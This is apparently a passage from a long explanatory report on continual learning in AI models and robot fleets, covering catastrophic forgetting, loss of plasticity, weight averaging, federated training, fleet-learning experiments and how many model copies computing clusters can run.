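Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. If the engineer alternates between wet and dry cups, each dry cup pulls w₁ back towards 4, and w₂ rises to make up the difference until both weights reach 4. If half the examples are old, learning the same number of new ones takes twice the computation. The bigger difficulty is that a copy's new owner doesn't have the original data and can replay only the examples they have collected themselves.

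Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, needs no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ is its importance to that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance is roughly the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities on old examples, so it is high for weights that strongly affect the old answers. On dry cups, w₂ is multiplied by 0, so it has no importance. The penalty therefore applies only to changes in w₁, and training settles with both weights at 4.

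The method stores two extra numbers for every weight, which would take 13.4 GB for π0.5 at 16 bits. Someone also has to calculate each weight's importance while the old data is still available, though a developer could do this and supply the results with the weights. In a large network, however, many weights matter at least a little to old tasks, so a penalty strong enough to prevent forgetting also hinders new learning.

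Separate adapters avoid the conflict by giving each task its own added weights. The system must then select which adapter to load, and training one does not improve the others. Transformer also argues that adapters suit small updates better than large changes of skill.

In a sparse update, the engineer trains only some of the weights. If only w₂ can change, it rises to 4 and the grip on dry cups stays correct. If only w₁ can change, it rises to 8 and the robot grips dry cups with twice the right force, which is worse than training both weights. Which weights the engineer trains therefore matters more than how few.

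Experiments also suggest that changes in the weights predict forgetting poorly. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared possible predictors in a small image-recognition network. The total size of the weight changes explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, and a version that counted important weights more heavily explained 58%. The change in the network's outputs on the new task, measured by KL divergence, explained 96%.

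The same researchers examined a claim that reinforcement learning forgets little because it changes few weights. They found that 16-bit rounding had erased many of the small updates. With 32-bit weights, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer confined to a few weights.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

A task often has several equally good solutions, some closer than others to what the model already does. In the image experiment, a network that had learned about digits and clothing was then trained to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. Suppose the network already answers "4" to a picture of a 4 with 70% probability. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the network and rewards the correct ones, so it mostly strengthens "4". Imitation trains the network to give the labels a person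 supplied. If that label is "8" for every even digit, the network's outputs have to change a lot for little gain in accuracy.

In the experiment, the network forgot more about clothing when it imitated arbitrary labels than when it was trained with reinforcement learning. But when Shenfeld and colleagues had it imitate the correct labels closest to its existing outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore explained the difference in forgetting better than the choice of algorithm did.

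They found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in a 3-billion-weight language model that learned mathematics, science and tool use separately. They also found it in OpenVLA, which learned to pick up a can in simulation and was then tested on opening and closing drawers, which it could do before this training. Output change was less closely linked to forgetting in the language models, where it explained 71% of the variation.

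In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one task and tested them on others. The models trained by imitation learned from correct answers written by a larger model. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Imitation, new task | Imitation, other tasks | Reinforcement, new task | Reinforcement, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
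| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

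A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under imitation, but the models then learned the new task less well. Training on correct answers that the model had written before training started also caused severe forgetting. Forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data, which takes less computation than generating answers at every step. Chen and colleagues agree that learning from the model's current outputs is what protects old skills, but they found cases in which the KL divergence did not predict forgetting.

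Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is often missing outside the laboratory. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations instead. One version of the model answers a question without help, while a second version, the teacher, has an expert's answer in its prompt. The first version then learns from the teacher by distillation. A demonstration can make the same model much better at a task. On tool-use problems, the base model solved 42% without a demonstration and all of them with one.

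A 7-billion-weight model trained this way learned to answer science questions, then to use tools, then to reason about medicine, and kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary imitation, earlier skills declined as soon as training on the next one began. The method also taught the model facts about natural disasters in 2025. The model then got every detail right in 89% of its answers, compared with 80% after imitation and 91% for a model given the correct article with each question.

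Self-distillation also reduced the damage from examples that contain only final answers, the kind that may have harmed the small models' arithmetic. Ordinary imitation of such examples lowered a reasoning model's medical score from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its reasoning by 29%, while self-distillation raised the score to 43.7%. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that a model forgot less when it learned from its own attempts than when it imitated its teacher's answers.

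Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long, and it doesn't prevent all forgetting. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On science questions, a 14-billion-weight model scored 7 points higher with self-distillation than with imitation, but a 3-billion-weight model scored lower. The method may therefore be least useful for the small models that fit on phones and robots.

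### When a network stops learning well

A network can become worse at learning new skills without forgetting its old ones. This is called loss of plasticity. One possible cause is that some units have stopped responding. Many networks contain units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If such a unit's input is 2x − 10 and x never exceeds 3, its output is always 0. Changing the weight slightly would still give 0, so the gradient is also 0, and training on such data cannot make the unit respond again.

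In 2024, Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained on long sequences of image-recognition tasks and on reinforcement-learning problems gradually became no better at learning than a much shallower network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly gives new random weights to a small share of the least-used units. Smaller networks lost plasticity earlier in their experiments, which left open whether large language models would lose it at all.

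*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports experiments on models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models learned eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle up to 47 times with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a temporary copy on Vietnamese, a ninth language, to measure how efficiently it learned. They reset the optimizer for each language, so an outdated optimizer state could not explain any decline.

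Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million weights. The largest model improved for longer before it declined. The delay did not grow in proportion to model size, so extra weights postpone the problem but probably do not prevent it. Models that learned from a steady mix of languages also lost plasticity.

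A deployed copy is likely to receive far less training than this. Seven cycles use 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 for each of the 83 million weights. Fine-tuning π0.5 on the 448,000 examples in the earlier estimate would use about 0.13 tokens per weight. But the original training also counts. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight before its release, so a copy may already be harder to teach when its owner receives it.

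*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in OLMo-1B, an open language model with 1 billion weights. The paper compares a version trained on 3 trillion tokens with an earlier one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both learned to follow instructions, the longer-trained model did up to 3% worse on a test of that skill and 2% worse on a set of science questions. A 7-billion-weight version showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

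To find out why, Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to small models at different stages of training. The noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and fine-tuning had a similar effect. Longer training therefore seems to leave the weights more sensitive to any change. Smaller updates reduce the damage but also limit what the model can learn. Longer pretraining can therefore make fine-tuning harder, but the evidence is strongest in small models.

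Developers can reduce the problem with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models trained with more decay than the usual 0.1 did better after fine-tuning. Among the models trained longest, a decay of 0.1 gave the best score before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best score afterwards. So the checkpoint that scores best at release may not be the best one to copy and train further.

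### Lost restraints

A chatbot's refusals of dangerous requests depend on its weights, so further training can weaken them like any other skill. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could compromise a model's safety even when users did not intend it. A dataset of ordinary requests and helpful answers contains no refusals, just as the wet-cup examples contained no dry cups. Training on it can make the model more likely to comply with requests in general, and the loss does not penalize the model for failing to refuse dangerous ones.

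Chen and colleagues included two safety tests for this reason. Their results favour reinforcement learning, but the losses in the table average the safety tests with tests of other abilities, so a small average loss could hide a larger loss of refusals. There is good evidence that harmless-looking training can weaken restraints, but these figures do not show by how much.

An operator can use the same remedies as for other forgotten skills, such as adding examples of refusals to the new data. Chen and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a little retraining can restore forgotten behaviour, but the operator first has to notice the loss. Filters and a robot's speed limits are safer from this kind of loss if they run in separate software, because training the model does not change them. Earlier safety tests, like the approvals described before, no longer apply once the weights change.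 *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods of aligning models also assume a single unchanging model.

### How hard is continual learning?

Transformer reports that Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and expects it to remain unsolved for several years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast that it is a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, as described earlier.

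By early October 2026, published research had not yet borne out Douglas's forecast, if a solution means lasting learning in the weights. Self-distillation is the strongest support for it, but the method's main test covered three skills and some forgetting remained. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), published in July, still describes near-seamless learning of new tasks as something such methods "have claimed". NC State's *Researchers Improve AI’s Ability to Learn New Tasks Without Sacrificing Performance* (2026), a university press release, says a framework called CHEEM avoids losses on old tasks. The experiments on small language models showed both forgetting and loss of plasticity.

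The forecast looks better if stored notes count as learning. *When Memories Get Good* considers them an adequate substitute for most practical purposes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that larger systems will need no special method to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may also be closer than people assume.

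The two sides also disagree about what has to be solved. Most of the remedies above help a model keep its skills after a person has chosen the task and supplied examples or a reward. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was solving, as well as keep its old memories. He thinks Nested Learning probably just makes models "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, who led that work, also doubts it is enough.

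*What are the real problems of continual learning?* similarly argues that the field concentrated on the wrong problems and that people still learn better than AI. Amodei could therefore be right that forgetting will soon be solved, and Patel right that models will still not learn a job the way a new employee does. Learning on the job is the harder problem, and robots make it more pressing. Dohare told Transformer that much of the public debate considers only language models, whereas a robot can meet a far wider range of situations.

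## Combining what many copies learn

If a hospital robot's weights change as it learns to open a stiff cupboard, an engineer can pass on the skill by copying those weights to a second robot. But this erases anything the second robot has learned in its own weights. An operator whose robots all keep learning needs a way to combine the changes.

Hinton argues that digital AI has a major advantage over brains because thousands of identical copies can study different datasets and then share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. He says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In an interview excerpt from CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he adds that copies with a trillion weights would exchange around a trillion bits, and that each copy would benefit from the experience of all the others. This requires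 computation that is immortal in Hinton's sense, because averaging is only useful if a given weight has the same function in every copy.

### Averaging after a single step

Hinton's claim is exactly true if the copies average after every training step. Suppose n copies start with the same weights w, and copy i computes a gradient gᵢ from its own examples. After one step its weights are w − ηgᵢ, so the average over all the copies is

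w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

If every copy has the same number of examples, the average of their gradients is the gradient of the loss on all the examples together. Averaging the weights therefore gives the same result as one training step on the pooled data. If the numbers differ, copies with more examples must count proportionally more in the average.

In the motor example, a gradient of −16 and a learning rate of 0.05 moved the weight from 3 to 3.8. Suppose robot A takes that step, while robot B measures that a 1 cm movement takes 5 turns, which gives a gradient of −4 and a new weight of 3.2. The average of the two weights is 3.5. A single robot trained on both examples together would have an average gradient of −10, and its weight would also become 3 + 0.5 = 3.5.

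Data centres train large models this way. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different examples, and the groups average their gradients before every update. The Adam optimizer divides by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients, and averaging after that division instead of before it would give a different result.

Combining what the copies learn is difficult because they have to exchange so much data. Hinton's trillion bits amount to only one bit for each of a trillion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the changes would take 27 minutes to send over the 10-gigabit link in the earlier example. Data centres have much faster links, but robots in separate buildings could not exchange all their changes after every step.

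### Averaging after longer training

The copies could exchange less data by training separately for longer, but then the average may be wrong. Suppose robots A and B share one weight w, and their losses are

L_A = ½w² and L_B = (9/2)(w − 10)²

Robot A does best with a weight of 0 and robot B with a weight of 10. If each trains until its loss stops falling, the average of their weights is 5, and their losses add up to 12.5 + 112.5 = 125. To find the best shared weight, set the gradient of the combined loss to zero:

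w + 9(w − 10) = 0, so w = 9

The combined loss is then only 40.5 + 4.5 = 45. The best shared weight is close to 10 because the same error adds nine times as much to robot B's loss as to robot A's. During training, this makes B's gradient steeper. Once both robots have finished training, their gradients are zero, and the two final weights no longer show which robot's loss is more sensitive to errors.

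Averaging more often reduces the problem. In the table, both robots use a learning rate of 0.1, average their weights after a set number of steps, and continue from the average. They repeat this until the average stops changing.

| Steps between averages | Final shared weight | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 45 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 63 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 88 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 124 |

Each robot could also report how much each weight affects its performance, using importance values like those in elastic weight consolidation. If one robot has a weight of 0 with importance 1, and the other has a weight of 10 with importance 9, the weighted average is (1 × 0 + 9 × 10)/10 = 9. In a large network this is only approximate, because the effect of one weight depends on the others.

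Even the best shared weight can leave one robot worse off. At w = 9, robot A has a loss of 40.5, but it could have had none by keeping its own weight. Hinton's statement that every copy benefits therefore holds only if the copies need the same behaviour or the network can tell their situations apart. In the earlier grip example, the "wet" input let one set of weights suit both wet and dry cups.

Averaging can fail completely if the networks started from different random weights. For example, a network could have two units that each multiply the input x by a weight and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. With weights of 1 and −1, it outputs 3 for both x = 3 and x = −3. A second network with the same units in the opposite order has weights of −1 and 1 and gives the same outputs. But if the two networks are averaged, both weights are 0, so the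 result always outputs 0. Copies of one checkpoint start with their units in the same order, so they are much safer to average.

Adapters can have the same problem. Suppose one robot's adapter has B = 1 and A = 1, and another's has B = −1 and A = −1. Both add BA = 1 to the original weight. If the operator averages B and A separately, both become 0 and the adapter does nothing. The operator can average the products BA instead, but the result may need an adapter of higher rank.

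### Federated averaging and low-communication training

Federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues at Google proposed in 2016, lets devices train separately for short periods. A server sends the current weights to a group of devices. Each device trains for a few passes over its own data and returns its new weights or the changes. The server averages them, counting devices with more examples more heavily, and starts another round. Google has used the method to improve word prediction on phone keyboards without collecting what people type.

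Taking more local steps reduces the data exchanged but increases the error shown in the table above. Some later versions also add a penalty when a device's weights move far from the shared weights. This keeps the devices' weights closer together, but each device learns less per round.

For a policy the size of π0.5, each robot would have to send 6.7 GB per round at 16 bits, or about 54 MB with an adapter 0.8% of that size. The robot's data stays on the robot, but someone who sees its weight changes can sometimes reconstruct part of that data. Operators can reduce this risk by adding noise or by encrypting the changes so that the server can read only their sum.

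DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to language models. Each group of chips trains its own copy for hundreds of steps with a version of Adam. The program then averages the changes and treats the result as a gradient for a second optimizer, which updates the shared weights. The second optimizer uses momentum, so changes in the same direction build up over several rounds. With eight groups, the model performed as well as one trained with an exchange after every step, and the groups communicated 500 times less. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-weight model across machines on three continents.

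These results suggest that large networks tolerate separate training much better than the one-weight example does. One likely reason is that a large network has many good settings of its weights, so the copies can improve without their weights becoming very different. But these experiments used data-centre chips, and many robots don't have enough onboard computing power to train.

### One learner for sixteen robots

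Robots in current fleets mostly send their recordings to a central learner, which trains one policy on all the recordings and sends it back. This avoids averaging the weights of separately trained robots. In the two-robot example, the central learner would have both losses and could move directly towards 9. The robots need only enough computing power to run the policy, and not even that if it runs in the cloud.

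SOP, a system that Pan and colleagues published in 2026, connects a fleet to a cloud learner in this way. Each robot sends its recordings and receives new weights on its own schedule, so the robots don't have to wait for one another. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues built on SOP to train a single policy with 16 two-armed robots. Four of the robots restocked grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other twelve worked in groups of three on longer tasks: making tea, fruit juice or cocktails, and packing shoes.

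The policy was based on π0.5. Each robot ran a copy, and a person took over when the robot needed correction. After each attempt, the robot uploaded a recording labeled as a success or failure. The learner trained on roughly equal amounts of new and older recordings, which should limit forgetting. It sent out new weights every 50 training steps, and each robot loaded them between attempts. In a separate measurement with 16 robots, a recording typically took 41 seconds to reach the learner, and new weights took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

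Only the policy went to the robots. The critic and a related value network stayed on the central machines, so a robot that lost its connection could not continue this kind of learning.

The value network was designed for recordings of very uneven quality. Suppose that in some situation the critic gives seven recorded movements a value of 0.2 and three a value of 0.9. The average, 0.41, understates what the robot could achieve by choosing the better movements. The value network instead learned the distribution of values, and training used a high point in it, such as the 80th percentile, which here is 0.9. When the network's predictions were uncertain, the program used a lower point to avoid overestimating the value. On the long tasks, the final policy scored 0.91 with this method and 0.78 with a more conventional one that learned a single number.

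The fleet trained for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of experience. The table's figures for all eight tasks combine success rates for the grocery work with scores for the long tasks.

| Training | Long tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Imitation with human corrections | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| The new method, old recordings only | 0.79 | 0.88 |
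| The new method, after fleet training | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Human judges scored each step of the long tasks, giving 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a success with a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure. A robot could therefore score well without finishing the task. If every lost point came from a failed step, and failures were independent, a score of 0.91 would mean the robot completed every step of a six-step task only 57% of the time. The true rate could be higher, because a step that needed a retry loses half a point but still counts as completed.

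On the long tasks, the score rose from 0.68 to 0.79 before the fleet started training, which was nearly half of the total improvement. At that stage, Wang and colleagues used 652 hours of old recordings, including failures, whereas the imitation policy learned from only the 337 hours of demonstrations. The later rise to 0.91 is better evidence for learning from the fleet. But they tested only one fleet size, so their results don't show how much the number of robots mattered.

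RECAP, the method behind the π*0.6 policy described earlier, alternates between collecting data and retraining the policy. The policy learns from labels that mark which groups of movements were better, for example because they raised the estimated chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7. It also learns from the worse movements, and the operator then asks it for "good" ones. Wang and colleagues adapted RECAP to train a single policy on eight tasks, so their version's lower score may not reflect how well the original works.

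### Learning from the fleet's own successes

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with up to 96 robots, using an approach called Collective Experience Learning. Each of the five tasks had its own policy, based on π0. The policies ran on cloud servers, so the robots received movements instead of weights.

After training on human demonstrations, the policies succeeded in 36.3% of attempts on average. Operators then took over when the robots made mistakes, and training on these corrections raised the average to 81.0%. After that, the policies learned only from the robots' own movements.

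A policy can improve by imitating its own successes because good choices are more common among successes than among all attempts. Suppose a robot grips a box from the left in half its attempts and from the right in the other half. The left grip works 80% of the time and the right 40%, so the robot succeeds in 60% of attempts, and two-thirds of its successes use the left grip. If it learns to choose left two-thirds of the time, its success rate rises to 66.7%. Yu and colleagues prove that a small enough training step of this kind improves the success rate, provided the recordings come from the current policy.

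They also had to train the policy more on the parts of the task it performed poorly. Their program takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end of each failed attempt. It searches the successful attempts for similar moments by comparing camera images and joint positions, allowing for differences in the robots' speed. It keeps the ten closest matches, adds one second of movement before and after each, and uses those movements more often in training.

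For each recorded group of movements, the program updates a priority:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap with the matches

The priority starts at 0.5. If the group lies entirely within one match, its priority becomes 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. Without a match it falls to 0.44, so a matched group is about three times as likely as an unmatched one to appear in the next training batch. The factor of 0.88 makes older failures count less. The program never imitates the failed movements.

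This selection made a large difference in a phone-packaging test with 16 robots, which had to put a phone, a charger and other items in a box and close the lid. The policy's success rate started at 79.2%. It rose to 86.7% with the selection method but fell to 64.2% when the policy imitated all the successes equally, so collecting more successful attempts does not guarantee a better policy. The method was sensitive to its settings. The success rate was 70.8% with a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.88, and 75.0% when the cloud servers loaded new weights every 100 training steps instead of every 500.

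### When a larger fleet helps

Yu and colleagues tested every policy on two robots that had not supplied training data, with 60 attempts on each. The table shows success rates by the number of robots that took part in the last stage of training.

| Task | Before | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | | | |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | | 83.3% | 94.2% | 98.3% | | | |
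| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | | | |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | | | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% | | |
| Packaging a phone | 79.2% | | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

With the largest fleet for each task, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Only phone packaging used 96 robots. On that task, six people operating the robots by hand succeeded in 75.0% of attempts, though the best reached 95%.

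Small fleets sometimes made the policies worse. With eight robots, success fell by 6.7 points on stool assembly and 8.3 points on phone packaging. Yu and colleagues suggest that the small fleets recorded too few kinds of success to match the policy's failures.

The earlier stage, in which people corrected the robots, could do even more damage when it used a single robot. Success on stool assembly fell from 63.3% to 1.7%, and on phone charging from 15.8% to 0.8%. The policy may have become too specialized to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. That would lower its success on the two test robots, but might not on the training robot.

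These results do not show whether the larger fleets did better because they had more robots or because they had more data. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots supplied roughly six times as much as 16. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare 96 robots working for one day with 16 robots working for six days. The improvement from 64 to 96 robots on phone packaging could also be due to chance, since it was only four successes in 120 attempts.

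The comparisons with other methods are weaker evidence than the comparison with the starting policies. Yu and colleagues' version of RECAP reached 75.0% on phone packaging, slightly below the starting policy, but it used only one round of improvement, while the original method uses several. RLT, the single-robot method described earlier, reached 85.0%, but after about 40 attempts by one robot, far less experience than the 96 robots had.

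### People, interruptions and data

The fleet still needed a lot of human work. In one run of nearly seven working hours, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, while operators labelled the outcomes, reset the objects and watched for safety problems. Outside the lunch break, only 65 robots on average were carrying out the task at any moment. Technical faults took up 1.3% of robot time, or about one of the 31 idle robots. Most of the others were presumably waiting for someone to reset the scene or label the result.

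A fault interrupted some part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the rest kept working. Yu and colleagues replayed the recorded timings on a computer and found that a system that waited for every robot before each update would have collected 33% as many attempts. Federated averaging would have the same problem if the server waited for every device, so practical systems usually continue without the slow ones.

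Central learning also requires a fast connection. One attempt at phone packaging took up 1.58 GB, and each robot finished one about every four minutes. The average data rate per robot was therefore

(1.58 × 8 gigabits) ÷ 240 seconds ≈ 0.053 gigabits per second,

or 53 megabits per second. For 96 robots this comes to about 5.1 gigabits per second, or a sixth of the capacity of the 30-gigabit link between the robots and the cloud. A household that can upload 20 megabits per second would need more than ten minutes to send each recording, while the robot produced a new one every four minutes.

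Three uncompressed images of 224 × 224 pixels take up 0.45 MB, so 3,500 such sets take up 1.58 GB, which is almost the entire file. Video compression could probably make the recordings smaller by a factor of ten or more, although it might remove details that matter for precise work.

A robot produces 6.7 GB of uncompressed recordings, the size of π0.5's weights, in about 17 minutes. After an hour of training, it would upload less by sending its weight changes than by sending its recordings, and far less by sending only an adapter. Averaging may therefore become more attractive as robots become powerful enough to train themselves, particularly in homes where people don't want to upload video.

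### Untested conditions

Neither fleet experiment took place in people's homes. Wang and colleagues varied the objects, shelf layouts and instructions, but staff were there to correct the robots. In the larger experiment, staff labelled and reset every attempt. A household robot would have to recognise many of its own failures and deal with their consequences, such as a broken cup.

Each experiment also used only one model of robot. The tests on two new robots show that the policies can work despite small differences between machines of the same type, but not that a central learner could combine recordings from robots with different arms, hands or cameras. Experience from one type might make another perform worse.

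The training runs lasted hours, too short to show what happens as robots wear out, seasons change and owners ask for new tasks. A policy that learns for months could also forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones. Wang and colleagues used older recordings to train one policy on eight tasks, but did not measure its skills over months. Yu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, so their results do not show whether learning one task would worsen performance on another.

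Researchers from AgiBot, the company that makes the robots, took part in both studies. An independent group could test the central claim more strictly by sending one policy to several kinds of robot in ordinary buildings and comparing shared learning with separate learning on the same total amount of data.

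## How copies spread and why they are hard to withdraw

A developer can store thousands of copies of a model for little money, but running them takes chips and electricity. A 20-terabyte hard disk can hold twenty copies of a model with a trillion 8-bit weights, and it uses no power when unplugged. Running one of those copies takes eight data-centre chips, by the earlier estimate, and a server with that many can draw about 10 kilowatts. Carl Shulman, who researches the economics of AI, says in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that software can be copied freely, but somebody has to pay for each piece of hardware. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

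The supply of chips therefore limits how many copies can run at once much more than it limits how many exist, so a developer can rarely be sure that every copy of a released model has been deleted.

### How many copies a training cluster could run

A developer that has finished training a model can use the same chips to run it. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, and inference takes about 2. Suppose the model has N weights and the cluster trained it on D tokens in T seconds. The cluster then performs 6ND/T operations a second, and producing one token takes 2N operations, so the cluster could produce

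(6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T tokens per second.

A cluster that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days could then use it to generate about 11.6 million tokens a second. If each copy generates 50 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read, the cluster could run about 230,000 copies. The number of weights doesn't affect this estimate because a larger model takes proportionally more work both to train and to run.

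A "copy" in this calculation is one stream of text with its own context. Many copies can share one set of weights in memory, because a server can read the weights once and use them for many requests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, would produce about 400,000 tokens a second. This assumes 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. At that rate, 29 racks could run all 230,000 streams with as few as 29 sets of weights loaded.

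Longer inputs reduce this number sharply, because the chips have to process the whole input first and then reread a larger KV cache for every new token. Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips together could produce 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. If the same ratio applied, the 230,000 streams in the example would need about 1,200 racks instead of 29. Agents that work through large collections of code or documents often need inputs this long.

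The formula also assumes that the chips work as efficiently during inference as during training. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips run inference at 5 to 30% of their maximum speed. If a cluster reached 40% in training but only 10% in inference, the number of copies would fall from 230,000 to about 58,000.

Reinforcement learning can raise or lower the number of copies a developer can run. If it takes as much computation as the first phase of training, a developer who still wants to finish in 90 days needs a cluster twice as large, which could run twice as many copies. But reinforcement learning also teaches models to write long chains of reasoning. If a task takes 100 times as many tokens, the same chips can complete only 1% as many tasks in a given time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that using more computation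 at inference will reduce the number of copies a developer can run on the day a model is ready.

The number of copies also tends to rise as developers train larger models. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* explains that developers usually train a larger model on more data, so the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of the computation needed to run the model. If a developer doubles both the weights and the training tokens, training takes four times as much computation, but running each copy takes only twice as much. The computation used for training could then run twice as many copies as before.

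### Estimates for real companies

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, enough for 4.4 million simultaneous streams at 50 tokens a second. It used two measures to convert this output into human work. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, while GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for software tasks that would take a person a day. Combining the two measures gave 7 million "digital workers", with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks the models can do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

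Forecasts for 2027 give similar numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts about a million copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of one leading company's computing power. That forecast assumes the software will become much more efficient by the end of 2027.

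A company may serve millions of separate requests at once, but reported groups of agents working together are much smaller. In early 2026, Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code for a processor. Cursor, which makes programming software, reported running hundreds of agents on a single project to build a web browser. Getting copies to divide up one job is a separate problem that more chips do not solve.

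### Robots need bodies

Computing power is a much weaker limit on the number of robots. By the earlier calculation, a B100 chip could complete a call to the robot policy π0 in 3.2 milliseconds. If each robot called the model once a second, one chip could serve about 300 robots, and about 70 chips could serve 22,000. A real service would need more chips, because software never uses a chip's full capacity and robots do not spread their calls evenly. Factories would still take far longer to build the robots than a data centre would to load their policy.

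Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots makers shipped in the first half of 2026. The table shows four counts.

| Source of the count | What it covers | Robots shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | More than 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | More than 30,000 |
| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | China | More than 40,000 |

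The first figure comes from WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), the next two from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the last from 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. The counts may differ partly because of what each includes as a humanoid. Unitree, the second-largest maker, objects to counting wheeled robots with a human-like upper body, which its rival Agibot sells, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The two research firms also differ on individual makers. Counterpoint counts 9,700 robots for Agibot, while Smart Analytics Global counts 8,400. The firms' lower totals are safer to use for estimates, since the industry groups have an interest in high numbers, but all four counts amount to thousands of robots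 a month.

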